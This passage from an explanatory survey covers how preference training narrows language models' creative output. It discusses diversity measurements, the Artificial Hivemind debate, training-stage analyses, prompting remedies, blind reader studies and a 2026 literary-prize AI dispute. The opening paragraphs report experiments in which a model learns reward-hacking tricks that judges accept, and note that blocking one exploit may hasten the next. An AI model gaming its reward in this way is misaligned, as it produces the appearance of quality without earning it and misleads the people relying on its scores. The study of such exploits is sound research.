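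The researchers trained a small model in 36 main runs with seven judges. In 12 of the runs the model adopted a trick, and the first one it adopted was always the one with the highest exposure. Choosing the trick that each judge accepted most often would have correctly predicted the first trick in only six of those 12 runs. In ten further runs with predictions recorded in advance, the predictions based on exposure were correct in nine.

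These runs were artificial in an important way because the researchers added the tricks to the model's earlier training data. The untrained model had produced them on its own only 19 times in about 175,000 responses. Exposure predicted only the first exploit. In several runs, a different trick that the judge accepted more often became the main exploit later. Blocking the predicted exploit may make the next one appear sooner.

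Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. When honest answers usually fail, a trick is often the only response in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. On easy problems, most honest answers earn the same reward as the trick, so the trick has little advantage. Stories have no correct answer that earns full marks, and a reward model can always score one slightly higher for mentioning a galaxy. Easy prompts may therefore prevent less exploitation in story writing than in mathematics.

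Nobody has yet tested this method on creative writing, where it would need a substitute for the answer key. A developer could add a suspected trick to a sample of stories, measure how much the reward model's scores rise, and ask readers whether the stories have improved. The developer could then take the unearned part of the rise, meaning the part not justified by better stories, and multiply it by how often the untrained model uses the trick. The result would be a rough equivalent of exposure. Readers would probably give clear answers about self-praise or padding. But some would like a twist ending or a galactic setting, and the developer would have to decide how much of the higher score was unearned.

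## Measurements of how varied aligned models are

A simple word count was enough to detect the repetition in the galactic stories, but repetition is often harder to find because two stories can share a plot and hardly any words. To measure variety, researchers need many outputs for the same prompt, a way to compare them, and some idea of how varied the outputs should be.

### Comparing words, meanings and plots

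The simplest measures count distinct word sequences. They are easy to compute and check, but they miss ideas repeated in different words. "Time is a river" and "The hours sweep us downstream" share no words but make much the same comparison, while "Time is a thief" shares three of its four words with "Time is a river" and makes a different one.

An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers and is designed to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. Subtracting the average similarity of all pairs from 1 gives a diversity score.

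Diversity scores based on counting distinct word sequences and those based on embeddings can move in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, had versions of the open model Olmo 3 write 16 stories per prompt. The finished reasoning model used more varied wording than the original model but told more similar stories. The score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

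Sets of outputs that vary in different ways can also have the same average similarity. For example, ten mild rephrasings of one idea can have the same average as eight near-copies and two outliers. Some researchers sort outputs by idea and calculate an effective number of ideas, which is the exponential of the entropy of their shares. Three equally common metaphors give an effective number of 3, while three with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give about 1.9.

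People can compare plots directly by reading a reference story and two others, then picking the one whose plot is closer to the reference. This is easier than rating similarity on a scale, but the result depends on which other stories are in the pool.

### Why the baseline matters

Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, whether people or models write them. Suppose researchers collect bedtime stories from different people and from one model, and measure these average similarities.

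| Prompt | Texts on unrelated subjects | Stories by different people | Stories by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story about a lost kitten | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| A story about anything | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The model's kitten stories look extremely repetitive compared with unrelated texts, but only slightly repetitive compared with people's stories, because everyone who follows the prompt writes about a lost kitten. The model reduces variety most, relative to people, on the second prompt, although its stories there are less alike than its kitten stories.

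Stories written for similar prompts can also serve as a baseline. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026) compared 51,240 stories by five models on 213 features of plot, character and narration. Stories by different models for the same prompt were about 41% closer together than stories for different prompts on similar subjects. Prompts can dictate some of these features, but the figure barely changed when Sedaghat Payam excluded the ones most closely related to each prompt. However, this removed only about two of the 213 features per prompt, so the figure could hardly have changed much. The comparison also lacks human writers, who might have converged too if given the same prompts.

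### One model, then many

Jiang and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this question, using 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations with chatbots. They tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered every request 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of randomness.

In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity of the 50 answers was above 0.8. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Min-p sampling at a much higher temperature reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

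Different models resembled each other nearly as much. Average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from unrelated developers, scored 0.81, and both used phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, which is less surprising because one company makes both.

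For each request, the researchers also found the 50 most similar answers, which came from about eight different models on average. If each model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would have come from a single model.

In the most widely reproduced result, the 25 models gave 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map of their embeddings, the answers formed two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

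### What the re-evaluation changed

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged three parts of this account in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They collected 9,000 new metaphors on 12 topics from 15 mostly newer models, and Jiang and colleagues gave them answers from 43 of the original models.

The new embeddings did not support the claim of two clusters. A two-dimensional map captured only 25–41% of their variation, and every clustering method found more than two groups. Schaeffer and colleagues then had a language model label what each answer compared time to. An answer could contain several comparisons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

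| Time compared to | 750 new answers | 2,150 original answers |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

One metaphor dominates, and the others are rare. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics, which made it a favourable example for the original argument.

This correction doesn't make the models look more creative, since one dominant metaphor is arguably worse than two. Much of the scattering also came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors instead of choosing one. Among the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, and 85% used the river.

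The second challenge was to the baseline. Answers to unrelated requests had a median similarity of 0.11, which any two on-topic answers to the same request would exceed. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. The 61.2% in the original experiment is still two to three times as high, so a real effect remains, but it is much smaller than the first baseline suggested.

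The stricter baseline also has problems. It leaves out every pair that shares an idea, though people would produce many such pairs too, since the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time. An excess over this baseline therefore shows that models repeat ideas, but not that they repeat them more than people do. However, the baseline consists of models' answers, so any style they all share raises it and makes the remaining effect look smaller. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but didn't use them because they suspected that most came from language models.

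The third dispute is over remedies. Jiang and colleagues concluded from the min-p result that developers needed to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about others, especially since human ratings collected by min-p's own creators don't show that it increases variety.

All five tested rewordings of the request increased the spread of the embeddings. The strongest, which described the model as a poet known for startling images, raised the effective number of directions of variation in one model's answers from 17.4 to 28.9. Among answers that could be sorted by idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings.

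The number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. Some of the extra variety may therefore be odd wording. Nobody rated the quality of the reworded answers, so the experiment shows that prompting can change these measures, but not whether readers would be better off.

Another version of *Artificial Hivemind* reports the same similarity figures but is more cautious on all three points. It describes the clusters as "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", warns that random pairs are not a matched baseline, and presents changes to training as one part of a broader approach.

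### Stories by models and by people

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, June 2026) added the missing comparison with human writers. It used 44 prompts from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts, each with two stories by different people. Each story was 200 to 300 words long and had at least 100 upvotes. The two writers had posted within 15 minutes of each other, so it was unlikely that one had copied the other. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, each wrote two stories per prompt.

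People judged 100 sets of three stories, with two judges for each set. The judges agreed with each other 86% of the time.

| Reference story | Choice of closer story | Result | Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a model | Same model or a person | Same model, 100% | 7 |
| By a model | Another model or a person | Other model, 91.1% | 28 |
| By a person | A model or another person | Model, 72.7% | 11 |

The last row is the strangest, because it suggests that a person's story is usually closer to a model's than to another person's. But it is based on only 11 sets. Both judges chose the model's story in eight of them, and coin flips would give eight or more about one time in nine.

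Automated judgements on 53,240 sets support this finding. Thennal D K and Hatzel had GPT-5 summarise each story's themes, events and outcome, then compared embeddings of the summaries. This method matched the human judges 82% of the time. When a person wrote the reference story, it rated the other person's story as closer to the reference than a model's only 30.8% of the time. For most models, the equivalent figure was between 80% and 90%.

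The researchers attribute this to leading models writing something like an average story. If people's stories are points spread around a circle, the models' stories are bunched near the centre. Each person's story is then closer to the centre than to most other people's stories. A model can therefore write stories that resemble many people's and still offer far less variety than those people do together.

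The small models in the study, versions of Olmo with seven billion parameters, wrote stories that were similar to each other but unlike those of people. When these were pooled with human stories, a person's story was therefore no closer to a model's than to another person's. By this account, more capable models' stories have become more like typical human stories without becoming more varied.

The comparison favours the human writers in one respect, because their two stories always came from different authors, while a model's two stories came from the same model. A single novelist might also repeat herself. This objection doesn't apply to the second row of the table, where the stories came from different models. It also matters little to a developer, because one model serves millions of readers who would otherwise have read many authors.

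### Which stage of training narrows the output

If preference training causes the loss of variety, variety should drop during that stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues could check this because the developers of Olmo 3 released a copy of the model after each stage. They measured embedding diversity on 15 tasks, from summaries to stories. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

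| Version | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Most of the loss of variety came during supervised tuning, before any preference training. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million answers by two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect that this narrow source caused the loss. The Instruct version started from the tuned Think model and recovered some variety when it learned from a broader mix of data, so it had more variety left to lose when DPO began.

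Experiments on another model family gave similar results. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 continue poems. The diversity score fell from 45.4% for the original model to 20.8% after supervised tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Supervised tuning again caused the larger drop, but DPO removed almost half of the remaining diversity.

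Preference training can considerably reduce the variety of a model's output, but it isn't the only cause or always the main one. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that the supervised version of Olmo repeated its own plots less than the later versions trained with DPO and reinforcement learning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised tuning can increase or decrease variety, depending on the model and the data.

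The training data seem to explain many of these differences. In the caption experiment, supervised tuning and DPO on varied human captions increased variety. Olmo's Think version learned from two models that had probably lost much of their variety in training. If so, those models' earlier reinforcement or preference training indirectly caused some of the loss that appears at the supervised stage.

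Clichés can also come from specific training texts. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the chat markers separating a user's turn from the model's also reduce variety in story completion, and that a high temperature doesn't restore it.

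Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping because it came from wrong answers. On tasks with right answers, Karouzos and colleagues could separate the loss of wrong answers from the loss of different correct ones. When they looked only at correct answers, less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one set of programming problems, while 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

Stories can't be split the same way, because no answer key marks the bad ones. An AI judge preferred both finished models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time, while the effective number of different stories per 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Versions trained only by reinforcement learning on other tasks kept almost all of the original variety, but their stories were no better than the original's. A developer can't get variety that readers would want just by going back to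 the original model.

### A liking for familiar text

Preference data could make a model's outputs less varied even if the training algorithm were perfect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that raters favour familiar text, citing psychological research that people tend to like what they have seen before and what is easy to process. They measure a text's familiarity by the probability an untuned language model gives it.

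One test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. When one answer was more predictable by one standard deviation, its odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating were 42–47% higher, so it won about 59% of the time. In four other preference datasets, the more predictable answer won 54–62% of comparisons.

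A small bias of this kind matters because training can amplify it through the sharpening described in the theory section. If the reward model learns odds of 1.42 exactly and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1, ideal training multiplies the frequency of the more predictable answer relative to its rival by 1.42^10, or about 33.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues derive a general version by splitting the reward into two parts:

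reward = true quality + α × log(original probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the exact solution for RLHF gives

new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

When several stories are equally good, only the first factor makes one more likely than another. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and a story that was three times as likely as an equally good one becomes nine times as likely. Creative prompts have many equally good answers, so the model often favors one over another only because it is more familiar.

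The evidence for the bias is weaker than the mathematics. The answers were matched on correctness but not on clarity, so raters may have preferred predictable answers because they were easier to follow, which is a real merit. HelpSteer also contains general requests to an assistant, so the size of the bias may be different for fiction. The direction of the bias does fit Ismayilzada and colleagues' finding that members of the public gave lower ratings to stories unlike the rest.

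Human taste can't be the whole explanation either, because a GPT model's judgments produced some of the preference pairs for Olmo's Instruct version, and GPT-4 labeled one of the four additional datasets. AI judges may also prefer predictable text, perhaps because they learned to from people.

### Rewarding unusual winners

The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several remedies that change the training. In 2025, Chung and colleagues modified preference training for creative writing so that unusual answers count for more. Diversity-weighted DPO does this by giving extra weight to pairs in which the preferred text differs from the other answers to the same prompt.

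The 60–40 split from the theory section can show how this works and what drawbacks it can have. In this example, there are 100 comparisons between a conventional story and an unusual one, and β is 0.1. A weight of 1 is ordinary DPO.

| Weight on the unusual story's wins | Weighted wins, conventional to unusual | Share of unusual stories after ideal training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 to 40 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 60 to 60 | 50% |
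| 2 | 60 to 80 | 95% |

A weight of 1.5 balances the two stories exactly, but a slightly larger one makes the model write the less popular story nearly every time. The swings would be smaller in real training, but the example shows why a developer would have to tune the weight carefully and check quality separately. The method also doesn't boost an unusual story that loses all its comparisons, which is a sensible guard against nonsense.

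Creative Preference Optimization, by Ismayilzada and colleagues (2025), rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness, which comes closer to the standard definition of creativity than a single preference label does. Its success depends on how well it measures novelty and surprise. A model could raise an embedding-based novelty score with peculiar wording, and AI judges may struggle to separate novelty from quality, as they did in the earlier study of short stories. Any loss of quality therefore depends on how heavily novelty is weighted and how easily the model can inflate its novelty score.

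DivPO, another method in the survey, selects preference pairs to preserve rare, high-quality answers. Karouzos and colleagues recommend intervening earlier, by collecting the examples for supervised tuning from more than one or two models. They expect this to slow the loss of variety but doubt that it would change how varied the final model is, since their two versions of Olmo ended up with similar levels of variety.

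### Asking for several answers at once

Prompting can make a finished model's answers more varied without retraining it. In one example from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, a model asked five times for a joke about cars told the same joke each time. Their method, Verbalized Sampling, asks the model for five answers at once, with a probability for each. With this prompt, the model wrote five different jokes about cars.

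Their explanation is that training has narrowed the model's responses to each kind of request toward the most typical one. For "tell me a joke", that is one particular joke. For a request for five jokes with their probabilities, it is a varied list, which can reflect the range of jokes the model saw in its original training.

The table shows results for GPT-4.1. Each cell lists embedding diversity followed by quality as scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Higher is better for both.

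| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 10.6 / 68.6 | 10.6 / 65.6 | 15.2 / 63.7 |
| Stories | 19.0 / 59.7 | 27.8 / 54.9 | 29.2 / 54.5 |
| Jokes | 27.0 / 84.3 | 58.0 / 83.3 | 60.2 / 83.4 |

Quality fell by about five points for poems and stories and by one point for jokes. The drop varied between models. The diversity score of Gemini 2.5 Pro's stories rose from 23.4 to 34.6 with no loss of quality, while the quality of Llama 3.1 70B's stories fell by six points. A variant that asks for five more answers in each later turn of the conversation raised the diversity score of GPT-4.1's stories to 30.8 and lowered their quality by less than one point. Every version takes more computing than generating a single answer, and someone still has to choose from the list.

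For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list, and human ratings show the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes 1.83 when the model wrote them one at a time, 2.93 when it wrote a list and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling. Asking for probabilities mattered more for stories, where the three ratings were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06. The raters judged only variety, so the evidence that quality holds up comes from one AI judge.

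A later comparison was less favourable to Verbalized Sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested models on simple questions with many correct answers and measured how many of those answers they found. With up to 50 attempts, GPT-4o found 89.8% of them when simply asked for all the answers, and 68.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. A small Llama model found 88.6% and 79.2%, respectively. Listing known answers is a different skill from writing stories, but the result adds to the suspicion that most of Verbalized Sampling's benefit comes from asking for a list.

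Other simple remedies did little to make plots more varied. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier stories by the models in its group and told it to write something as different as possible. The models repeated themselves less, but their stories were still much closer to each other's than to people's. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 made the supervised version of Olmo less repetitive but had little effect on the versions after DPO and reinforcement learning. These results are consistent with the success of rewording in the metaphor experiment, because answers can become much more varied and still vary less than those of human authors.

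Average distance is also a poor way to tell whether asking for a list gives different users different answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues collected 30 answers per prompt, which takes six lists of five. Suppose a model gave the same five jokes in all six lists. Of the 435 possible pairs, 360 would still consist of two different jokes, so the diversity score would be 83% of the score for 30 equally distinct jokes, even though every user would see the same five. Counting the distinct jokes across all the lists would reveal the repetition.

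## Blind reading experiments and a literary prize dispute

Many of the training experiments relied on an AI judge to decide whether the writing had improved. In a blind reading experiment, people judge finished texts without knowing who or what wrote them. The model has no reward model to exploit, so a trick such as padding helps only if it also works on human readers.

If readers prefer a finished chatbot's writing to human writing, that doesn't show whether preference learning or another stage of training was responsible. The result also depends heavily on which human texts the researchers pick for the comparison.

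Porter and Machery (2024) made this kind of experiment widely known with *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They had GPT-3.5 imitate ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky, and used the first five poems it wrote in each style instead of picking the best. When 1,634 people guessed whether poems were by a person or a machine, they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Another 696 people rated poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm, and gave the AI poems higher marks overall.

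Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. Most participants seldom read poetry, and their inexperience probably contributed a lot to GPT-3.5's success, since its writing was weak even by the standards of 2024.

### Six stories and 1,682 readers

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran a larger experiment with fiction, published in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* reports that 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by humans and three by AI. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports instead that every participant read all six, which would have let them compare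 the two kinds directly.

The participants rated the story's quality and how engaging it was. The researchers also told them who had written it, sometimes falsely. Readers tended to rate the AI stories higher, especially when they wrongly believed that a person had written them. The news agency dpa (2026) reported that they couldn't reliably tell AI stories from human ones.

Each participant read one story, so each of the six stories had about 280 readers. That is plenty for measuring how much the public likes those six stories, but much less useful for comparing AI fiction with human fiction in general, because the sample has only three stories of each kind. Three stories can be chosen from six in 20 ways, so if authorship made no difference to quality, all three AI stories would still outrank all three human ones one time in 20.

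More readers wouldn't fix this. Suppose people's ratings of the same story have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the average ratings of different stories by the same kind of author, AI or human, have a standard deviation of 0.5. With three stories on each side, the difference between the AI and human averages has a standard error of about 0.41. Nearly all of that error comes from the choice of stories, so it would still be about 0.41 with a million readers.

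Appel, Malecki and colleagues used a better design for this question in *I, ChatGPT*. Each of 380 people read one story from a pool of 200, without being told that some were by ChatGPT. If humans wrote half the stories and ratings varied as in the example above, the standard error would be roughly 0.15, with less than a quarter as many readers. The AI and human stories did equally well on novelty and entertainment. But readers of the AI stories were less "transported" (absorbed in the story's world), and a statistical analysis linked this to ChatGPT's sparing use of personal pronouns. A test in which readers judged only which story was better written could easily miss that difference.

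The choice of texts can also bias a comparison when the set is small. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, gave 20 people two stories by GPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia. The AI stories did slightly better, but readers picking a favourite at random would have chosen an AI story two-thirds of the time.

### What an author's name does to a rating

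In the Villanova study, the effect of the labels is easier to trust than the difference between AI and human stories. Researchers can show the same story under different labels, so differences in quality between stories don't affect the comparison.

Larger studies confirm that labels affect how readers judge writing. Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, describes 16 experiments with 27,000 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. People who believed that AI was involved found the same writing less authentic and enjoyed it less. The researchers changed the story's perspective, made the AI seem more human and presented the text as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, takes this as a sign of a lasting preference for human-made art.

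The same gap could also arise because readers favour text credited to humans. Only a comparison with unlabelled text can distinguish the two explanations. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, made that comparison with persuasive writing and found that crediting a human expert raised people's opinion of a text, while crediting AI did little to lower it. Results from advertising copy may not apply to fiction, because fiction readers often care whether anyone lived through something like the events described.

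Readers who rate a story lower may still want to finish it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, showed 654 people part of a short story and asked how much money or effort they would give up to read the rest. Those told that AI wrote it judged it more harshly but were willing to give up about as much as the others.

For preference learning, an "AI-written" label matters less during training than when people use the model. Raters usually compare two AI outputs, so a general dislike of AI writing cancels out. But chatbot users know that a machine wrote the story, so blind ratings will tend to overstate how much they enjoy it, even if those ratings rank different models correctly.

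### Trained writers before and after fine-tuning

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared one set of human-written passages with two kinds of AI text. They recruited 28 writers from leading US master's programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. The brief contained 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed outline of what should happen.

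GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models of 2024, got the same brief. This produced 150 pairs of passages, one human and one AI in each pair, covering 50 authors.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors. They bought the author's complete works as e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the content of each one. They then trained the model to reconstruct each passage from its description. The training used only examples of the author's prose, with no preference labels or reward model. The researchers excluded the original passages that the writers had been asked to imitate. Each tuned model wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with each of three human-written ones, giving 90 pairs.

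The 28 writers and 516 college-educated people from the US and UK judged the pairs without knowing which passage was by AI. No writer judged their own work. Readers saw only the two passages when judging quality, but also saw the original author's version when judging style. The table shows how often they chose the AI text.

| AI text and question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
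| Prompted, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, better written | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The trained writers' preference for human writing over the prompted text looks smaller in these percentages than in the paper's odds ratios, which the paper describes as a six- to eightfold preference. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Because the writers always chose one of the two, the second odds are the inverse of the first, and the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that the writers chose the human passage about 2.8 times as often as the AI one, not eight times.

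The experts clearly disliked the prompted text but mildly preferred the fine-tuned text. The 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure runs from about 52% to 63%, so the result on quality is much less certain than the one on style.

Those experts, however, mostly agreed on which of the fine-tuned pairs the AI had won and which it had lost. Their agreement about quality in these pairs was 0.67 on a scale where chance gives 0, which means that two experts picked the same passage about 84% of the time. General readers agreed far less, at 0.12, so their 70% is an average over very divided opinions.

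The paper also reports that the fine-tuned models won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors. That count pools all the votes, and 21 of the 24 judges for each pair were general readers. It therefore mostly measures general readers' taste and doesn't show that experts preferred the AI's version for nearly every author.

All the human texts were imitations written to someone else's outline, and a good writer may do better with her own material and voice. The experiment also didn't compare the quality of the AI passages with that of the famous authors' originals. The results do show that a model could beat capable human writers at a short, tightly specified task.

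### Bad habits or missing ability

The trained writers had a low opinion of the prompted text. The models may have been unable to write better, or their training may have given them a default style that hid what they could do.

The small amount of fine-tuning needed favours the second explanation. The median cost was $81 per author, including $3 for generating 100,000 words, and training on more of an author's text didn't produce better results. If the model had been learning to write from scratch, more examples should have helped. It had probably acquired most of the skill when it first learned to predict text. But the 20 extracts in the brief weren't enough to bring that skill out, so the default style must be hard to override by prompting.

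Part of the improvement still came from new learning. Each tuned model was trained on one author's complete works, while the prompted models were given only the brief. This fits the larger gain on style, where knowledge of the author helps most. The prompted results also average three models, and only GPT-4o was fine-tuned.

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the removal of stylistic quirks, particularly clichés. Pangram, a commercial program for detecting AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The trained writers tended to like prompted passages less when their detection scores were higher. But cliché density accounted for only 16% of that relationship, and three measured features together accounted for 25%, which leaves most of it unexplained.

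Even if bad habits were the main problem, preference training may not have caused them. GPT-4o had also gone through supervised tuning, which removed more variety than preference training did in the open models that Karouzos and colleagues examined. A cleaner experiment would give the same author's books to copies of an open model from before and after preference training, then ask trained writers to compare the results. If the earlier copy already wrote clichés when prompted, preference training would not be their cause.

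General readers slightly preferred the prompted text to the human text (57%), as one might expect if preference training had fitted the models to ordinary taste. Fine-tuning, which involved no preference judgements, raised that figure to 70%, and experts also liked the fine-tuned text better than the prompted text. So the models' default style didn't simply please the public at the experts' expense.

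### A prize story under suspicion

Literary prizes with anonymous judging come closest to a blind experiment outside the laboratory. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is free to enter and received more than 7,800 stories in 2026. Judges don't know the writers' names, and at least seven people read each winning story over several rounds. The judges choose the winners together, so they are less independent than Amabile's rules for expert judges require. Granta, a British literary magazine, had published the winning stories on its website for more than ten years but had no say in choosing them.

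In May 2026, days after the regional winners were announced, people began to claim on social media that AI had written the Caribbean winner. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) traces the allegation to a post in which Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, called the award a Turing test "of sorts". Pangram then ran the prize's archive through its AI detector and alleged, in *AI is writing prize-winning fiction*, that three of the five regional winners of 2026 showed strong signs of AI use. The company sells the detector, so it had an interest in the result.

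The Commonwealth Foundation, which organises the prize, had not used AI detectors. Its director-general, Farook (2026), explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that uploading unpublished fiction would raise problems of consent and ownership, and that the tools make mistakes. All the shortlisted writers had stated that they used no AI. Farook wrote that the prize had to work on a "principle of trust" until a reliable test existed.

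Granta's publisher, Rausing (2026), wrote that the magazine had shown the story to Claude, which concluded that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Claude also pointed to passages with the kind of odd, specific detail that models rarely produce unprompted. Rausing acknowledged that the accusation might reflect AI bias, and said that people might never know the truth. Claude's assessment was weak evidence. AI judges have rated literary-sounding nonsense highly, so their impressions of prose need checking, and nothing in the story could confirm this one.

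The foundation's staff spent a month reviewing the stories. They interviewed all the regional winners about how they had worked. They also examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, again without AI tools. In her final statement, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, Farook (2026) said the foundation was satisfied that AI had not been used to write the winning stories. On 30 June, the disputed story won the overall prize. The chair of the judges, Louise Doughty, called it "an original, poetic and deeply moving story" in the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize*.

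Granta, which had by then changed its editorial policy, ended the partnership. ITWeb Africa reported the split in *AI authorship ends Granta’s partnership with Commonwealth short story*, a headline that treats the alleged AI authorship as fact, although no inquiry has established it. The foundation stood by the judges but accepted that its procedures needed improvement. It postponed the opening of the 2027 prize to January so it could review the entry rules, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Commonwealth Foundation delays entry for 2027 Short Story Prize*.

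A similar dispute followed that autumn. The Atlantic reported that Pangram had classified the story that won the Caine Prize for African Writing as entirely AI-generated, except for a quotation from another writer's poem. The author denied it. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the prize interviewed the author, analysed the metadata of drafts and let the award stand. The prize will now require AI declarations from shortlisted writers and publishers who submit stories. *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (Bartlett, 2026) reports that the case raised questions about racial bias and about who gets to define human writing.

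Laboratory results can't settle such cases. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, Pangram flagged none of the 150 human passages, but with so small a sample, the true error rate could have been as high as 2% even for similar writing. All the writers lived in the United States, and the detector might make more mistakes with Caribbean or Zimbabwean fiction, which draws on other traditions and kinds of English. A negative result wouldn't clear anyone either, since Pangram missed nearly all the passages written by fine-tuned models.

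The Commonwealth case is poor evidence that AI can fool expert judges, because the inquiry concluded that a person wrote the story. Even a proven case would be weak evidence of how good AI fiction usually is, since nobody knows how many AI-written entries the judges rejected among the thousands they read. The dispute is better evidence about readers, because judges praised a story that other people, reading with AI in mind, took for machine writing. Experiments on labels suggest that suspicion alone could have made those people like it less, although some may have had real objections to the prose.

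### Do readers get what they like?

The blind experiments can be read as evidence that preference training works, since it aims to produce text that people prefer. General readers chose the prompted AI passages over those of trained writers, and the Villanova participants favoured the AI stories. In a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. On this reading, critics who dislike the style are a minority with unusual taste.

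But these majorities are modest, and a model tuned to their tastes may produce nothing that other readers like. The readers in such experiments also resemble the crowd workers who often label preference data, so when they prefer a model's writing, it partly shows that the model was trained to please people like them. The gain from fine-tuning is also hard to reconcile with the claim that ordinary readers were already getting what they liked best.

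Trained writers rejected the default AI style by almost three to one, but they preferred the fine-tuned passages. Their expertise therefore didn't lead them to reject all AI writing, and at least in short passages, further training could remove what they objected to. This partly answers the objection that a single blind choice makes AI writing look better than it is by hiding faults that expertise or repeated reading would reveal.

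Repetition might also explain some of the experts' dislike. The 28 writers made about 51 comparisons each, while the general readers averaged 18. The writers therefore had more chances to notice the same phrases and may have tired of them by the end. Chakrabarty and colleagues' data are public, so it should be possible to check whether the writers liked the prompted text less as they went on.

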